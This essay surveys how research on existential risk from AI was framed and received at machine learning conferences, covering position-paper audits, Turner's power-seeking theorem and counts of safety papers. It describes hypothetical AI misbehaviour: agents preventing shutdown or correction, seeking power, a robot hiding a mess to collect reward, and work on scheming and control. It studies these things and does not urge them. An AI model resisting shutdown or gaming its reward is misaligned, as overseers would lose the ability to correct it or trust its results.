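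This argument doesn't require any individual system to have far-reaching goals, so it avoids the premises that the essayist found weakest in the paper by Ngo and colleagues. It resembles the essayist's own story. But it depends on predictions about economics and politics, which machine learning reviewers may be less qualified to judge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for a shared assumption, stated or not, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled, or if governments reacted to the first signs of trouble, the process might stop well short of catastrophe.

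The same ICML track included papers with very different priorities. Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty called theirs *AI safety should prioritize the future of work*. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Kulveit and colleagues also wrote about jobs, as one of the places where people could lose influence, so their dispute with Hazra's group is partly about whether the displacement of workers is a safety problem in its own right or a step toward something worse. The acceptance of Kulveit and colleagues' paper shows that a paper could state existential risk in its title and get through review, but not how many similar papers ICML turned away.

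### An audit of the 2025 position papers

The audit by Yang and colleagues is broader, covering 95 papers from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to classify each paper three times by its main type of claim, and kept the majority answer.

| Type of claim | What the authors do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Propose a change to an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
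| Normative | Propose a direction or commitment the field isn't pursuing | 33 | 17.3% |
| Descriptive | Describe the state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| Predictive | Forecast where the field is going or what will matter | 4 | 2.1% |

The sorting seems reliable enough for the main finding. A second language model sorted 85% of papers the same way as Gemini, and a person who did not know the models' answers matched Gemini on 81%. Even if every disagreement counted against the reformist group, that group would still make up over 60% of the total.

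Papers proposing new directions got about the same ratings as reformist papers, averaging 6.29 out of 10 against 6.24. NeurIPS reviewers used a ten-point scale and ICML reviewers a five-point one, so Yang and colleagues doubled the ICML ratings before combining them. Without this correction, new directions would seem to have a significant advantage, because two-thirds of those papers came from NeurIPS, where unadjusted ratings were higher. Within each conference the difference was small, at 0.25 points for NeurIPS and 0.04 for ICML.

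Papers with closer ties to evidence did not get higher ratings either. Yang and colleagues scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how closely it was tied to something concrete, such as a dataset, measurement or proposed experiment, and these scores had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (0.04). Adding a test of GPT-4 may therefore do little for a position paper's chances. However, the two language models agreed on only half of the scores, and the audit does not cover the main track, where Ngo and colleagues had to submit.

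ICML accepted 76% of the visible papers and NeurIPS 42%, but these are not acceptance rates, because withdrawn papers are missing. If ICML had rejected another 100 papers that were later withdrawn, the real rate would be 73 out of 196, or 37%, and the visible share would still be 76%. Comparisons between types of claim have the same problem. Across both conferences, 63.6% of papers proposing new directions were accepted, compared with 59.4% of reformist ones. That difference amounts to only one or two of the 33 papers proposing new directions, so a few hidden withdrawals could reverse it.

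Yang and colleagues also did not record whether a paper mentioned existential risk. Their example of a normative claim is that machine learning safety should be a mainstream research agenda, which someone could defend by citing only the failures of current chatbots. A paper motivated by fear of extinction could belong to any of the four groups, since its authors might call for a new research program, forecast a loss of human control, describe how little work exists on preventing that loss, or propose a better test for deception. To find out how reviewers treated papers that mentioned existential risk, someone would have to label those papers and compare the ratings again, ideally with the withdrawn papers included.

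## How did authors reword their work, and what did it cost?

Ngo and colleagues made their abstract milder but kept their argument about losing control of AI. Other authors changed more than the abstract. Some replaced a catastrophe with an accident that could happen today, turned an informal argument into a theorem, or reproduced the danger on a small scale in an existing system. Others saved their long-term reasons for the end of the paper or a separate post. Each change lets readers judge the technical work without first accepting that AI threatens humanity. But authors rarely explain these changes, and new wording alone isn't evidence of a strategy, since people also rewrite papers when they get better results or find mistakes.

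### A cleaning robot instead of a superintelligence

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues explained why they preferred to write about practical problems with current machine learning. They acknowledged that much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. But they thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that including them could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise.

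Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean the room.
- It covers a mess so that it no longer sees any mess, and collects its reward.
- It can't ask a person about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers what counts as trash.
- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
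- It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

A researcher can build any of these situations in a simulator and measure how often the robot fails. The side-effects papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020 addressed the first problem on this list, and their reviewers could argue over grids and penalties without discussing superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues gave precision as their reason for the change. They also mentioned that critics found the extreme scenarios speculative, but they did not say they were trying to get past reviewers.

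The drawback of rewording is the gap that speakers at SafeML later pointed out between solutions for current systems and solutions for advanced ones. For example, a robot might learn to avoid vases by recognizing fragile objects, but that skill would not make it any safer if it could also write software or persuade its owner to leave it switched on.

### A small version of the danger

Researchers can also stay close to the original fear by producing a harmless example of it. In the goal misgeneralization paper that ICML accepted in 2022, the researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

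A reviewer can check this result without any opinion about future AI, and it answers the objection that nobody has seen a competent agent pursue the wrong goal. But the researchers arranged the training so that "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and nothing in the training indicated which goal they meant. The experiment therefore shows that this failure is possible, but it provides little evidence about how often the failure would occur in more varied training, and none about whether the wrong goal would lead an agent to seek power. The authors kept their warning about more capable agents in the paper, so researchers can publish a demonstration without hiding their motive.

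### Long-term reasons in a separate place

Alexander Turner explained the motive for his work on side effects more fully outside his papers. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, he said he had started with two hopes. The practical one was a robot that does its job without breaking things. The ambitious one was that a penalty on side effects might let artificial general intelligence do useful work without changing the world too much, even if nobody could write down everything people want from it.

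By 2021 he was less excited about the second hope. He imagined developers having a knob that set how much impact their system could have. Competing companies would each decide on their own to turn it a little further, and he expected somebody to turn it too far. He also thought the method did not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system's goals match the ones its developers intended.

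These are serious objections to the long-term use of the method, but they didn't come up in the public NeurIPS reviews of his 2020 paper on side effects. An author who gives the long-term reasons elsewhere doesn't have to defend them to reviewers, but also misses the chance for reviewers to find flaws in them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner's best-known paper turned an old informal argument into mathematics. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain power, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Skeptics, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador in 2019, replied that people were projecting human instincts onto machines.

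Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by calculating what a perfect decision-maker would do under many possible reward functions, without assuming any instinct for power. They posted the first version in December 2019, and NeurIPS accepted a heavily revised one as a spotlight in 2021.

Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019) gives a small example. An agent can take some candy, or it can wait a step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps whichever of the three it gets, forever. An agent that cares mainly about the distant future will head for the outcome with the highest reward, and the reward for the single step of waiting will hardly matter.

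Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. There are six possible orders.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is the best move in four of the six cases because it can lead to two of the three outcomes. If it could lead to eight more, it would be best for 10 out of every 11 orders. If the candy stands for being switched off, a single outcome with no further choices, then by the same count most reward functions favor staying on.

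The result depends on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that maximizes only its next reward compares the reward for candy with the reward for waiting, and if both are random, each is equally likely to be higher.

Turner and colleagues also needed a measure of power. It's the average over possible reward functions that Ngo and colleagues later used, with two corrections:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(*s*, R) − R(*s*)]

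As before, V(*s*, R) is the value of situation *s* under reward function R, and γ sets how much the agent values future rewards. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current situation, which it can't change. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of having taken the candy is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of waiting is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

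In this example the move with more power is also the best one for most reward functions, but that isn't always so. On AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a turn to upgrade the teleporter would increase this person's power, but for most destinations it would be a waste of time. In a similar case in an appendix to the paper, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

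Turner and colleagues therefore had to state conditions. Their main theorem applies when a decision leads to one of two separate sets of final outcomes and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. It contains a copy if swapping the rewards between matching outcomes, as in the six rows above, turns any reward function that favors the smaller set into one that favors the larger.

### From the forum to the conference

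The forum post originally made a stronger claim than the final paper. In a comment about a year after publishing the post, Turner said it had first claimed, without conditions, that "optimal policies tend to seek power". He had made this claim partly because he misread one of his own results. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake, and Turner corrected the post and later rewrote much of it.

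The table compares the texts. The wording of version 6 comes from a podcast announcement, *TASP Ep 3: Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

| Text | Danger described | Result claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten forum post | Power-seeking may be why capable, goal-directed agents are "so dangerous by default" | Seeking power is often the best way to reach a goal, under stated conditions |
| Abstract of version 6 | Agents might stop people from switching them off or correcting them | Sufficient conditions, for a "class of neutral reward function distributions" |
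| Published abstract | Some researchers think agents would seek resources and power | With certain symmetries, "most reward functions" make seeking power optimal |

Better mathematics explains part of the difference between the two abstracts. The older theorems assumed that each situation's reward was an independent draw from the same distribution. In July 2021 Turner noted that the theorems no longer needed this assumption. They could do without it because, as the six rows above show, four of the six ways to assign any three different values favor waiting. The phrase "most reward functions" could then replace "neutral" distributions in the newer abstract.

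This doesn't explain why Turner and colleagues removed the sentence about preventing "deactivation and correction". They gave no reason, and they kept the idea in the paper. The published abstract, in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), still mentions environments in which the agent can be "shut down or destroyed". The introduction to the latest version includes Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computers to prove a mathematical hypothesis. In that version's discussion section, Turner and colleagues warn that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. A reader who got past the abstract could hardly miss the long-term motive, although the only keywords on the conference page are "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning".

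The second version also included a theorem concluding that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources. The final version presents this as a conjecture.

A year later, NeurIPS accepted a sequel with a much blunter opening. Turner and Tadepalli began the abstract of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by saying that if capable agents generally have an incentive to seek power, they will pose "enormous risks" as well as enormous benefits. Even if the milder abstract of 2021 helped the first paper, NeurIPS didn't require mildness in 2022. The two papers can't show more than that, because their reviewers and results were different.

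There is little record of the paper's earlier reviews. Before the paper was accepted, Turner wrote under his forum post that NeurIPS reviewers had given the paper two extremely positive reviews and a very negative one. He said the negative review had identified real shortcomings, which he had since fixed, and he expected the paper to do well at ICML or NeurIPS that year. His comment suggests that an earlier submission to NeurIPS had failed, but he didn't say so or mention any objection to the subject.

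In the same comment, Turner did give one strategic reason for submitting the paper. He did not plan to send his arguments to LeCun and other skeptics of the risk until the work had passed peer review, so he sought acceptance partly to get them to consider those arguments. This does not explain why he changed the abstract.

### What the title promised

A reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper complained that its title could make people think it proves a core argument for existential risk from AI. The reader counted about 19 definitions but found no simple description of the environments the theorem covers. That description would matter to anyone citing the result, because the theorem can stop applying after small changes to an environment.

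Turner and colleagues said that most reward functions in Pac-Man favor avoiding the ghosts, because a player who stays alive can reach thousands of endings instead of just one. The critic imagined a version in which a ghost moves at random. No plan would then lead to any particular ending with certainty, so the larger set of outcomes would no longer contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Staying alive would presumably still be a good idea for most purposes, but the argument for it would again be informal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet.

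Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation but rejected the broader complaint. He thought the complaint might have been fair a year earlier, when the paper was very different. Since then he had put more care into hedging than he had seen in most other work, and he thought that at some point an author hedges too much.

In the published conclusion, Turner and colleagues warn that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They note that real-world agents usually can't see everything relevant and rarely learn optimal behavior in training, and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions. Turner told AXRP that the paper alone shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk".

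The caveats are clear in the conclusion, but more people will see the title than read that far. "Optimal" and "tend" both have technical meanings here, and someone who sees only the title could easily take it to mean that good AI systems usually become power-hungry. The title is also nearly the same as a sentence Turner had withdrawn from his forum post because it was too general.

In May 2023 he added a harsher judgment to the top of the forum post. He called the paper beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In the theorem, an agent looks for whatever behavior earns the most reward. In actual training, developers use reward to adjust a network, and the finished network need not be trying to get reward. He recommended another of his posts, *Reward Is Not the Optimization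 Target*, and said that the 2022 sequel had treated reward more realistically.

Ngo and colleagues still cited the theorem in the paper ICLR published in 2024. The philosopher David Thorstad has since written a working paper on the limits of such results, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Because the argument passed peer review, it has a permanent place in the literature, where few readers will come across a warning that its main author added to a forum post.

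### Advice from colleagues

Researchers with long-term concerns have also argued about whether to write for conferences at all. David Krueger, who helped organize the 2017 alignment workshop, argued for it in a short 2023 forum post, "Publish or Perish". He had urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning venues. By his account, they replied that they could already talk to everyone they needed to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that nobody had time to learn.

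Krueger replied that they were overlooking people they had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise. He suggested that funders require work that other academics can follow. He also offered a cynical explanation for the reluctance: researchers who don't publish are safe from competitors and critics, and newcomers have to approach them personally.

Commenters objected that meeting academic standards meant doing needless work. Krueger conceded that this was partly true, but said it overlooked how the standards help the people who use them. An author can spend days writing a related-work section and learn nothing, but the section helps readers see which ideas are new. Turner also said that his negative reviewer had found real problems.

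Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave more practical guidance in "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field" (2022). They described for safety researchers how the field works, including the importance of benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare methods. On this view, an author who wants others to work on a safety problem should find a way to measure progress on it. This advice is easier to apply to problems like misbehaving image classifiers than to the gradual loss of human influence, which has no obvious test.

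Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out what machine learning researchers actually respond to. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they recruited 28 people from the authors of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021. The participants went through introductory material on AI risk and rated how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into a ranking, from most to least preferred:

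1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI"
2. Gates's own talk about how researchers see current and future AI
3. Sam Bowman's essay urging language researchers to engage with safety concerns
4. John Schulman's post on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's short essay "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
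8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred texts written by machine learning researchers for a machine learning audience, and texts that were more technical and less philosophical. The sample was small, and people who agree to read about AI risk may be more open to it than their colleagues. The items also differed in length, format and author, so the ranking can't show which feature made the difference. One of the two investigators had made the second-ranked item, which is another possible source of bias.

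Still, the ranking is better evidence for changing the style of an argument than for leaving the argument out. All eight items were about the safety of advanced AI, and Steinhardt, whose series came first, asks readers to take seriously the strange ways in which future systems may differ from present ones. Carlsmith came last, perhaps because his title named existential risk or because his talk was long and philosophical.

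### Gains and losses

Formal work gives skeptics something definite to criticize. A commenter on Turner's forum post thought the rest of the field had been hard to interest because there was nothing rigorous to criticize. Even if the formalism had a fatal flaw, the commenter wrote, being able to find it would be progress. The paper's history supports this, since Kosoy and Shah could show Turner exactly where his claim failed. That would have been much harder with a general argument about ambition in machines.

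Turner told AXRP that the work had significantly shifted the views of perhaps a handful of people. He said his main aim was to locate the source of the danger precisely enough to see where people could interrupt it, rather than to persuade alignment researchers, most of whom already agreed. He mentioned one possibility, an agent that picks each action by predicting whether a person would approve of it, without ranking the outcomes.

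Another commenter said the same theorem could be presented as good news. If keeping options open is usually optimal, then agents should usually avoid irreversible changes, which might reassure people who worry about AI. The commenter suspected that two people with different opinions about alignment would draw different conclusions from the bare theorems. Turner replied that an agent keeps its options open only until it uses them, and ends up at some final outcome like any other agent. The commenter then proposed an environment with one reversible path, where the optimistic reading might hold. So the paper's introduction and title did much to shape what readers thought the theorem showed.

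When authors choose the part of a problem that current methods can handle, they can also leave out an important part of the original worry. In a review on the forum, John Wentworth criticized the type of model Turner used, in which each situation is a single unit with no parts. Such a model has no natural way to represent resources or several agents competing for them, although that competition is central to the original worry. Turner agreed with the criticism.

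As a result, the proof best supports the least disputed step in the argument. Many skeptics would accept that an agent can't achieve its goal after being switched off. They are more likely to doubt that people would lose out when such an agent gains power. Turner and colleagues had no theorem for that step, and wrote that they did "not yet formally understand if, when, or why" power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

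## How much of this work reached the proceedings, and what went elsewhere?

When authors remove the long-term motive from a paper, nobody can identify that motive later by searching the proceedings. Researchers who have tried to measure this area have therefore counted papers on AI safety, a broader category that they define in different ways. Their totals show that safety became a common subject at the main conferences between 2020 and 2025. It is much harder to tell how many authors feared an existential catastrophe, or how much of their work they published elsewhere.

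### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted to the main tracks of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published 59% of these papers. The rest came from AAAI, a general AI conference, and from three conferences on language processing and three on ethics and society. Silva and Oduro asked whether safety researchers study harm to Black people, and found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract. They criticize the AI safety movement, but readers can use their counts without accepting that criticism.

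They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from the safety policies of leading AI companies and from published research agendas. They classed work on making an ordinary image classifier more robust separately, as reliability. They counted interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model represents information or reasons, as safety even when it studied a toy model.

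In the first of two coding stages, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because they could remove a paper later but could not recover one they had dropped. It classified 3,172 papers as safety. In the second stage, another version of the model rated whether the safety concern was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was a side note, which left 2,182, and the model assigned each remaining paper one main subject from a list of 19.

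| Year | Papers at all ten conferences | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

More than half of the safety papers date from 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. Almost all of them (97%) appeared at the machine learning and language conferences.

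Part of this growth probably comes from a change in what researchers study. The study counts an attack that fools an image classifier as reliability research, but counts an attack that gets a chatbot to break its rules as safety research. As researchers moved from image models to language models, the safety count would have gone up even if their motives had stayed the same. Theoretical work hardly grew. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (six papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (eight papers) because the rest of the field grew.

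### Twenty-eight papers on the most alarming subjects

Silva and Oduro drew attention to how few papers dealt with the dangers that people mention when they argue for AI safety in public.

| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
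| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy system can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| All other subjects | 423 | 19.4% |

In Silva and Oduro's count, scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. This figure supports the claim that few abstracts have one of these four topics as their main subject. That claim is narrower than their conclusion that the catastrophic risks the field cites in its public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

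Because each paper has only one main subject, a paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception could count as interpretability and be left out of the 28. The count of 28 also covers only four subjects, and adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and three papers on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave raises it to 181, or 8.3%. The theorem on power-seeking that Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021 would fit best under agent foundations, which is not one of the four, although few papers in the proceedings are closer to the original fear of losing control.

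Silva and Oduro also didn't ask whether a paper mentioned existential risk. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a warning about extinction in an introduction. The second stage was supposed to exclude papers whose abstracts mentioned safety only in passing. An author who studies interpretability out of fear of deceptive AI may write the same abstract as one who is curious about how networks work. Work can also be mistaken for research motivated by existential risk, since someone may study biological risk because of terrorism and never think about human extinction.

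The study does record whether an abstract mentions harm to people or social groups, and it found such mentions in 246 safety papers (11.3%). But Silva and Oduro instructed the model not to count catastrophic risk by itself, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people. For each paper, the model also described the harm in ten words or fewer, using the abstract's own terms. Once Silva and Oduro release their data, as they plan to, other researchers could search these descriptions for extinction or loss of control to get a minimum number of papers with an existential-risk framing.

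### How reliable the sorting is

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Google's Gemma 4, repeat the coding on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was important enough to the paper in the second. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so Silva and Oduro also calculated Cohen's kappa:

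κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for the first decision but only 0.46 for the second. The raters agreed on 85% of papers in the second decision, but a kappa of 0.46 implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance alone. Chance agreement was high because most papers passed this stage, and two raters who say yes to nearly every paper will often agree even if they don't read carefully.

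One of the two researchers then judged the 34 cases where the models disagreed about the second decision, and sided with the study's model in 29. This is reassuring, though nobody looked for papers on which both models made the same mistake.

The checks are weaker for the 28 papers. Silva and Oduro sorted the subjects into broad groups, seven for safety and seven for ethics, and reported 85% agreement across all 14. They gave no figure for the safety groups alone or for the 19 individual safety subjects. All 28 papers are in one group of 259, along with work on safeguards and on tests for harmful output, so this check would not detect an error if the model misclassified a paper about scheming as one about safeguards. But even if every paper in the group belonged with the 28, they would make up only 11.9% of safety research.

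### Why other counts differ

Silva and Oduro's text does not break down safety papers by conference. The closest available figures are from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), but these combine safety with ethics. Roytburg and Miller studied how often researchers in the two areas write papers together, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one area.

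To find the papers, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 titles and abstracts from 12 conferences for any of 216 keywords. The safety keywords included "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "testing" and "validation", which are common throughout machine learning. In a trial, the safety keywords found 91% of known safety papers but also picked up 41% of unrelated ones. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the matching papers and remove those mainly about something else.

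| Conference | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept as safety or ethics | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |

NeurIPS seems to have had the largest share, but differences in how the researchers collected or processed the abstracts may have affected the ranking. Gemini removed 47% of the NeurIPS papers that matched a keyword, 10% of those from ICML and only 2% of those from ICLR (middle columns), and it is unlikely that the same keywords were so much more accurate at one conference than at another. The figures leave out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025 because those proceedings were not yet in the database.

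Across all 12 conferences, Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, or 2.8% of everything they searched. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1% of their own collection. The percentages are similar, but the two studies differ greatly in which papers they count. Silva and Oduro compared the studies paper by paper and found 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. In their own first stage, they had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Most of the difference comes from papers on robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, which Roytburg and Miller included.

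Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used an even broader definition and looked beyond conferences. In November 2023 they searched two databases of published research for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and they followed citations from 11 influential papers. They read the candidates and kept the 383 whose authors stated a need for safe AI and whose results applied beyond one narrow use.

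The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as mislabeled examples in training data. The smallest was about undesirable behavior, including agents that modify themselves or bypass their rewards. A few papers in that group discussed existential risk directly.

| | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Main tracks of ten conferences | Proceedings of 12 conferences, including some workshops | Two databases, plus papers found through citations |
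| Period | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | Up to November 2023 |
| Robustness as safety | Only for language models and agents | Yes | Yes |
| Safety papers | 2,182 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | 383 |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research covers far more than existential risk, and their sample amply supports this. But they left out most preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they acknowledged are central to some safety communities. People worried about existential risk write a great deal on these forums, so a review that excludes them will make their share of the field look smaller than it is.

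### Acceptance rates by subject

Accepted papers alone can't show whether reviewers liked or disliked a subject. If researchers had submitted 4,000 safety papers to get the 1,282 that appeared in 2025, their acceptance rate would be 32%, the same as the overall rate that ICLR (2026) gives for its conference that year. If they had submitted 8,000, the rate would be 16% and reviewers would seem much less receptive, even though the proceedings would contain the same papers.

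Researchers can calculate acceptance rates by subject for ICLR because it publishes rejected papers. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected the abstracts and decisions for about 24,000 submissions from 2017 to 2024. A researcher could have a language model mark the abstracts that mention existential risk, then compare their acceptance rate with that of the rest. Published comparisons of subjects are less specific.

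*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) sorts submissions to ICLR 2020 into topics by their titles, abstracts and keywords. Papers on black-box adversarial attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model, had the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%. Papers on few-shot learning, in which a model learns from a handful of examples, had the lowest, 10.53%. The broader definitions of safety include adversarial attacks, so at least one kind of safety research was very well received. But an author can justify this research by the threat from present-day criminals, without mentioning existential risk. The topics may also have been tiny, since 8 acceptances out of 15 would give 53.33% and 2 out of 19 would give 10.53%.

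ICLR's subject areas are too broad to show much about safety research. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study that estimates how much of the text in peer reviews was written or substantially changed by language models, reports that authors placed 535 papers for ICLR 2024 in a single area covering fairness, safety and privacy. Even an acceptance rate for that area would not show how the safety papers did.

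Comparing subjects also requires looking beyond reviewers' scores. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) covers 146 topics at ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with the same score, acceptance rates differed between topics by up to a factor of eight. Papers in topics with high acceptance rates did better at every score, and their advantage was greatest, at 21 percentage points, for scores around 5.5. Area chairs can therefore decide differently on papers that reviewers rated equally. But the eightfold difference is the largest of many comparisons, and small topics can produce extreme ratios by chance.

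A preference for or against a subject would matter most for papers near the acceptance threshold. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) identifies 10,416 such papers at ICLR from 2019 to 2025, of which the conference accepted 47%. Their chances of acceptance ranged from about 12% for the lowest-scoring papers to 86% for the highest. A fair test would therefore need to compare papers with an existential-risk framing to others with nearly the same score.

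Withdrawals complicate these calculations, as they do for position papers. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which was 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions but 38.9% of the 13,763 that received a decision. Authors had withdrawn 5,042 papers, and the organizers had rejected others for breaking the rules.

### Forum posts and company reports

Some influential work on long-term risk never went through a conference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the technical agenda, is a preprint. Turner's harshest criticism of his own theorem appeared only on a forum.

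AI companies also publish safety research themselves. Silva and Oduro drew on a list of research directions that Anthropic's alignment team released in 2025. They also cited a 2024 preprint in which a large group of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested models for dangerous capabilities. The conference count includes only 11 papers on that subject in six years. A company can release such tests without waiting for reviewers, but readers then have no independent review to rely on.

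A count of preprints would not show how much research the conferences missed, because many authors post a preprint while they wait for a decision. The count would mix papers never submitted with papers under review, rejected papers and papers that later appeared in the proceedings. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out partly for this reason.

In a forum discussion about peer review, an alignment researcher gave four reasons why colleagues do not submit their work:

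- Review is slow, and people consider four months a good result.
- Conferences and journals have few reviewers who know alignment, so reviews dwell on distractions.
- Many reviewers put in little effort.
- Many alignment researchers have never learned to write a machine learning paper that gets accepted, and a bad first experience puts them off.

The list does not include hostility to existential risk, although some of the "distractions" could be complaints about the motive. It is one person's impression, but others have described parts of it. An independent researcher in the same discussion found the gap too wide to close without a teacher or academic collaborators. The first researcher replied that doctoral students spend much of their first year or two learning to write such papers. Krueger had heard similar explanations when he urged safety researchers to publish.

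Careless reviewing also seems to affect every subject. In 2026, ICLR ran two detectors for machine-written text on all its reviews and warned area chairs about any review that both flagged as entirely written by a language model. An alignment researcher who gets an empty or irrelevant review may have had the same bad luck as researchers in other subjects.

Some people in the field think they already get enough criticism from colleagues and forum readers. The researcher who made the list doubted this, and thought authors probably seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is unpleasant to receive and takes effort to use. The researcher also worried that alignment researchers would form cliques and, in their hurry, make logical mistakes with very serious consequences.

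### A journal for alignment research

The same researcher proposed a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews and return them within two weeks. Another participant preferred to pay people to review work on the existing forums, since a new journal would divide readers' attention.

In 2026, a group led by Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced plans for the Alignment Journal. Its first advisers were Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Krakovna had helped organize safety workshops at ICLR in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2022.

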